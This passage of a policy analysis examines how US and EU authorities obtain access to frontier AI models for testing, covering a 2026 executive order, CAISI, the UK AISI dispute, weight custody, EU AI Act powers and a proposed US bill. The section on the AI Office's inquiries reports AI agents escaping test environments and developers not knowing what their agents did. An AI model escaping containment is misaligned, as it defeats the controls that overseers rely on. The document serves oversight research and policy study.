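Section 3(a) requires officials to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a secret standard, and that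 foreign developers may hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

Section 3(b)(i) of the order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The government presumably has to test the model to answer, so it would get some access before the main access period begins. The order lists protections only for the main period, so a careful developer would want them in writing for the preliminary tests as well.

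The main access period, in section 3(b)(ii), would let developers give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company planned to release a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, government access could start on 30 January. There would be another month after the partner release to fix problems before the public launch, although the partners would already have the model.

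The order doesn't define "access," which could mean an API account or a copy of the weights. It requires appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which cover several rows of the table above. But it has no specific terms on who pays for a leak, who owns the results, what the government may publish or when it must delete its copy. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the order left safeguards for weights and trade secrets to be worked out later.

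Section 3(b)(iii) invites developers to choose the trusted partners together with the government. The aim is to let operators of important systems repair their software before attackers get the model. Choosing them jointly also gives officials influence over which companies receive a valuable product early. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use this influence against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

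Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days. The final text is much milder. But section 3(c) only limits how officials can interpret this section. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or an agency from using a power it already has.

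Companies may also feel they have little choice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise that a company that stays out faces no penalty but may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. These are lawyers' predictions from June 2026, before anyone had used the scheme.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. If the government ignored the promised protections, a participating developer couldn't sue under the order. To enforce them, it would need a signed agreement containing the same terms.

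### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in August 2026 and invited companies to a meeting about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

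By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework's release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left out open-source developers when they previewed it. Large companies that have read the framework can plan their launches around tests that smaller companies have to guess at.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under FOIA and obtained 132 pages of records in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The full framework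 does not seem to have become public since.

It makes sense to keep the questions and perhaps the threshold secret, because a leak would spoil the tests and could show attackers which techniques worry the NSA. The reason for keeping a blank copy of the access agreement secret is less clear. Publishing one would show whether the contract includes the protections named in the order, without revealing anything about a model or a test. The White House has been more open about its separate accord with AI companies. On 3 December it announced that signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

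### The halt to CAISI's public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they completed the order.

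Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies argued for keeping CAISI strong. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that excessive testing by any agency would slow down new products. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

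CAISI kept testing models internally after the order to stop publishing, so it still had access to them. It also published some work, including July assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. In October it helped write the guidance on rogue agents, National Law Review reported. By November it had again stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

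Secrecy can make voluntary sharing easier to arrange because the developer risks less bad publicity, but it also removes a reason for the developer to act on the findings. If CAISI privately reports a serious weakness and the company releases the model anyway, customers won't know. Publishing a short summary after release, as CAISI and UK AISI did in 2024, would solve much of this problem without revealing secrets before launch.

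### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, which came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

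Anthropic seems to have gone along with the White House's wish for US review before UK AISI tests. It didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and it announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access, including to international partners, "as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI.

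The British government responded that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. His account and the American official's could both be true if US agencies tested Astra first.

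The American reason has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in US systems, and their owners need time to repair them. But UK AISI's staff are among the least likely people to misuse what they find. The argument also applies more strongly to sending a copy of the weights abroad than to letting British testers send prompts through an API.

If US agencies used all 30 days and UK AISI then needed four weeks for its most thorough tests, the developer would have to delay releasing a finished model by 58 days. Few companies would want to wait that long, so UK AISI would probably get less time or have to test after release. The two governments could instead test at the same time, and UK AISI could share its findings only with the developer and CAISI until US agencies had repaired their systems.

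The harm would be greatest if "US first" became "US only". A developer that gave its models only to US agencies would lose a capable tester with a much larger budget than CAISI's, and the public would lose one of the few government sources of information on what the models can do.

### Could the government keep a borrowed model?

A government that borrows a model for testing might find it useful and keep it. An intelligence agency could want it for hacking, or a laboratory for research. There seems to be no public case of a US agency doing this with a model lent for safety testing, but the developer would have trouble finding out, especially if the copy were on a classified network.

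A contract can deal with the problem in several ways:

- It can limit the government to testing, and rule out military or intelligence operations and using the model's answers to train another one.
- It can require the developer's written consent before the testers pass the model to another agency.
- It can set an end date, require proof of deletion and let an inspector general check the records.
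- It can require a separate licence, at a normal price, before any agency uses the model for its own work.

The last term is useful because governments have legitimate reasons to use these models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 for research with the company's agreement. If the laboratory also tested o3 for dangerous abilities, the permissions for research and testing would need to be separate, so that it was clear which copy the laboratory could keep when the test ended.

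In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court gave some legal backing to confidentiality guarantees. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency trade secrets about its pesticides. The Court held that where the law had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality and limited the agency's use of the data, violating that guarantee could amount to taking Monsanto's property, for which the government owed compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted without that guarantee. A specific written limit on use therefore protects a developer much better than a general assurance of good faith.

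Compensation is an imperfect remedy because a court might award money without ordering the agency to give up the model. The government could also argue that the evidence is a state secret, which can end a lawsuit before the developer can prove its case. And a loan agreement may not stop the government from later demanding the model under a separate legal power. A developer that can't accept these risks has to keep either the weights or the decryption key.

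The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave developers another reason for caution. In March, after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, also announced that the government would phase out the company's tools over six months. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but Anthropic's lawsuits were still unresolved in June.

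The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a product the military wanted to use, so it is weak evidence that CAISI would misuse a model lent for testing. The Pentagon also objected to Anthropic's limits openly and isn't known to have ignored them in secret. The government's response should still worry a lender, because Anthropic risked losing business well beyond the original disagreement by standing by its terms. A developer that accused an agency of keeping a borrowed model could likewise have a good legal case but be unable to risk offending a powerful customer.

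The dispute also affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as the centre's director after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company. Still, Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was suing over the Pentagon's designation. It was evidently willing to let a government it didn't fully trust test its models. Neither side has said that the agreement involves handing over the weights.

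## Legal powers to demand access

Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI voluntarily. In the European Union, however, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand access to developers' models and to fine developers that refuse. In the United States, two senators have proposed a law that would let the Energy Department request model weights.

A law can entitle a public body to three different things:

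- Documents, such as test reports and training records. Officials can read what the developer wrote down but can't check it by running the model.
- Use of the model. Officials can run their own tests, at whatever depth the law allows, while the developer keeps the weights.
- The weights. With its own copy, a government can test the model on its own machines, using questions the developer never sees.

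A right to one of these doesn't automatically bring a right to the next.

### The EU AI Act, from request to fine

The AI Office normally begins by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical records the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check its compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in each request, according to the summary in its *Article 91*.

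Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying. It may also investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the company before access is requested. The Commission can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

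Article 78 requires officials to keep the developer's trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. An American developer has to negotiate for these protections. But Article 78 sets no deadline for deletion and provides no compensation for a leak. A developer could sue the EU for damages under the general treaty rules, though it would have to prove that the Commission was at fault.

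Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

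### Can the Commission demand the weights?

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows access requests to cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change its state during use, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This amounts to white-box access to the model and access to much of the company's internal systems.

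The implementing rules still do not clearly give the Commission a right to take a copy of the weights. A developer could offer white-box tools on its own servers and argue that this gives the Commission access to the weights. It could also argue in court that implementing rules may only fill in the details of the Act, and that these rules add a new power. The Commission has a decent reply, because the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad and source code is only an example of what it covers. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

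The regulation also has no procedure for moving, storing or returning weights. Its delivery rules cover electronically signed documents, with registered post and hand delivery as exceptions. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means and conditions, so the Commission would have to work out how to transfer weights case by case.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds and volumes for a model's responses, and a developer may not impose constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. These rules should help with common complaints from testers, such as the tight query limits and overloaded servers that Brundage and colleagues described.

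The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that record its access. This helps keep test questions private, but the developer loses one way to detect a stolen tester account or distillation of its model.

### Who may test for the Commission

The AI Office can do the work itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, citing the German technology site Heise, that the Commission was also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

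The Commission can also appoint outside experts. It may choose them from its scientific panel or a standing list, or through an open call or ordinary procurement. The experts must protect confidential information and maintain proper security. A developer can object to an expert it considers unsuitable, but cannot veto the appointment.

Independence may be the hardest requirement for an expert to meet. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. This is sensible, because a strict ban would rule out many of the people who have tested frontier models in any depth.

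### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

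The escapes from test environments then became the main concern. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about them in October and sent both more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Any power to demand documents is limited because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

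All of this falls under the power to ask for information. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used Article 92 to test a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They urge the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims.

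The EU got its best-known access to a frontier model by agreement. In May, Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a select group of mostly US companies and government agencies, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. By June, it had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides were negotiating a secure way to provide it, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA had Mythos 5 by September, three months after the first selected partners got it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Techzine reported that ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1.

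The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* argues, fairly, that a voluntary deal that took five months sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its powers. However, the Commission had those powers for only about the last five weeks of the talks. The Commission had said it would seek access if necessary, but it hasn't revealed whether saying so helped secure the deal. ENISA doesn't hold the Article 92 power.

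### The gap before release

The Commission may not be able to demand a model before its release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt whether it covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

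Even under the official's interpretation, the Commission would have no general right to test a well-contained model before launch. A developer might also avoid an EU evaluation by keeping a model for its own use or releasing it only outside the EU. CAISI and UK AISI can't compel developers to provide access, but both have tested unreleased models.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings. But the Commission first needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage, and it may struggle to get that evidence without access to the model.

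### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to giving independent outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a new model is at least as safe as one already assessed. After release, they are also supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

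The Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues point out that it could mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and they match these phrases to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They think black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model with a sudden jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result. The Commission hasn't adopted this scheme, so a developer can still argue that black-box access is appropriate for a major new model.

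The AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. The detailed commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, although Virkkunen has described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act. A developer that hasn't signed the Code can try to show that it complies with the Act in another way. The developer normally chooses the evaluators, so the Code helps private testers more than it helps the Commission.

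### Open-weight developers under the Act

The EU AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

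The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk. Its developer has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic, including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, that gives

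6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just under the threshold. With 35 trillion tokens, it would be just over.

The European Commission can download an open-weight model like anyone else. Its legal powers are useful for obtaining what the download leaves out, such as training code or test records. They are less useful against a danger discovered after release, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A fine may also be hard to collect from a developer with no assets in Europe.

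### The proposed US law

In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, test results and security measures. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stronger powers. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run a seven-year programme of classified and other tests. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and design. Developers that didn't comply couldn't deploy the model, and the bill counts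 an open-source release as deployment.

| | EU AI Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Proposed |
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ calculations) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Weights | Not in the Act, but listed in the implementing regulation | Listed in the bill |
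| Access before release | Doubtful | Yes |
| Who tests | AI Office or experts it appoints | Energy Department, with some third-party tests |
| Fine | At most €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | At least $1 million a day |

The American fine is a minimum, so a court could impose more. At the minimum rate, a developer's fines would reach $600 million after 600 days.

The bill has not yet left committee. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed its referral to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025 as the latest action. Unless it passes in the next few weeks, it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That may improve the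 prospects for some kind of AI law, though not necessarily this one.

The sponsors argue that AI's risks are growing "unchecked and underreported", and that developers should have to submit information before deploying a model (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025)). The Energy Department is a sensible choice for the most secret tests because it already has nuclear experts and cleared computers.

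*Review* (2025), a post on the personal blog Chemical Facility Security News, calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. This is a serious problem because the department would need expensive machines and staff to test every covered model, and slow testing could become an unofficial delay to release.

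The text also has no rules on how the department would move the weights, protect them or delete them afterwards. Existing secrecy laws would fill only part of this gap, since the Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't cover the laboratories' contractors. The list of harms to test for includes a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, which testers could not measure by running a model in a laboratory.

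The bill also sets no standard that a model has to meet, so it gives the department much more power to obtain a model than to stop its release. The department would report the test results to the developer and recommend rules to Congress, but the ban applies only to developers that fail to take part or to supply what the department requests. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests.

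### State audits and the White House Accord

US states have mostly asked for information. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

An audit duty lets an auditor examine a developer's safety work, which is useful if the auditor is competent and gets proper access. But it doesn't give state officials access to the model. They would have to rely on the auditor's findings, and couldn't investigate secret questions of their own without another legal power or the developer's consent.

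The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Six companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Crowell & Moring note that the signatories supported turning these steps into law only "over time".

On 3 December the White House announced that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, CNA (2026) reported. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. The auditor and the internal team report to that committee, and none of the four promises gives a public body access to a model.

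The Accord covers some companies that CAISI's agreements don't. Meta has signed the Accord, which commits it to hiring an auditor, but it isn't among CAISI's five partners and isn't known to have promised to let CAISI test its models. Microsoft is a CAISI partner but hasn't signed the Accord.

### Compulsion compared with consent

The clearest advantage of compulsion is that it covers developers who would otherwise refuse access, who may have the most to hide or just be in the greatest hurry. A voluntary system also puts a company that delays its release for a month of government tests at a disadvantage to a rival that launches at once. A legal duty to provide access removes that disadvantage if the government can enforce it against both companies. European and American officials would find that difficult with a Chinese developer that publishes weights and has little business in their territory.

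Legal powers can also guarantee deeper access than voluntary agreements do. OpenAI decided how much outside evaluators could see under its voluntary agreements. The European Commission can demand employee-level access and fine a company that refuses. A developer could contest the demand as excessive, but would have to give reasons to a regulator or a court.

A legal order can't easily make a developer cooperate beyond what it requires. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic told the government testers about known weaknesses in its safeguards. If the same disclosure could lead to a large fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to check every answer, and engineers would volunteer less. A developer might then supply only what the order listed, so the tester would have to know in advance to ask for the right agent software. It also isn't clear that Article 92 would let the Commission order a developer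 to train a helpful-only version of its model if none already existed. Access to the weights would partly solve this, because the Commission could try to remove the model's refusals itself.

Getting access by consent isn't always quicker than demanding it, as ENISA's five-month wait shows. Consent works best when the developer already trusts the tester and expects something useful in return. The formal route can also be slow, because the AI Office may have to request information, study the answers and consult the AI Board before it can ask for the model. Those steps could take longer than the time available for a pre-release test, even if the Act applied at that stage.

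Security is a stronger objection to demanding copies of the weights than to demanding use of the model. Under the invented theft risks used earlier, 2% a year for the developer's copy and 1% for a government's, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 2% to nearly 7% if five governments each held a copy for a year (1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁵). A law that let officials run deep tests on the developer's servers would avoid most of that extra risk, though tests for nuclear risks would still need a cleared facility.

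A government can also combine voluntary cooperation with legal powers, agreeing terms with willing developers and using its powers on those that refuse or delay. This keeps some of the frankness of a voluntary test, as long as developers expect officials to treat a weakness they report differently from one they conceal. The Commission is better placed to try this than CAISI or UK AISI, but its threat to use Article 92 will be more credible once it has completed an evaluation under that article.
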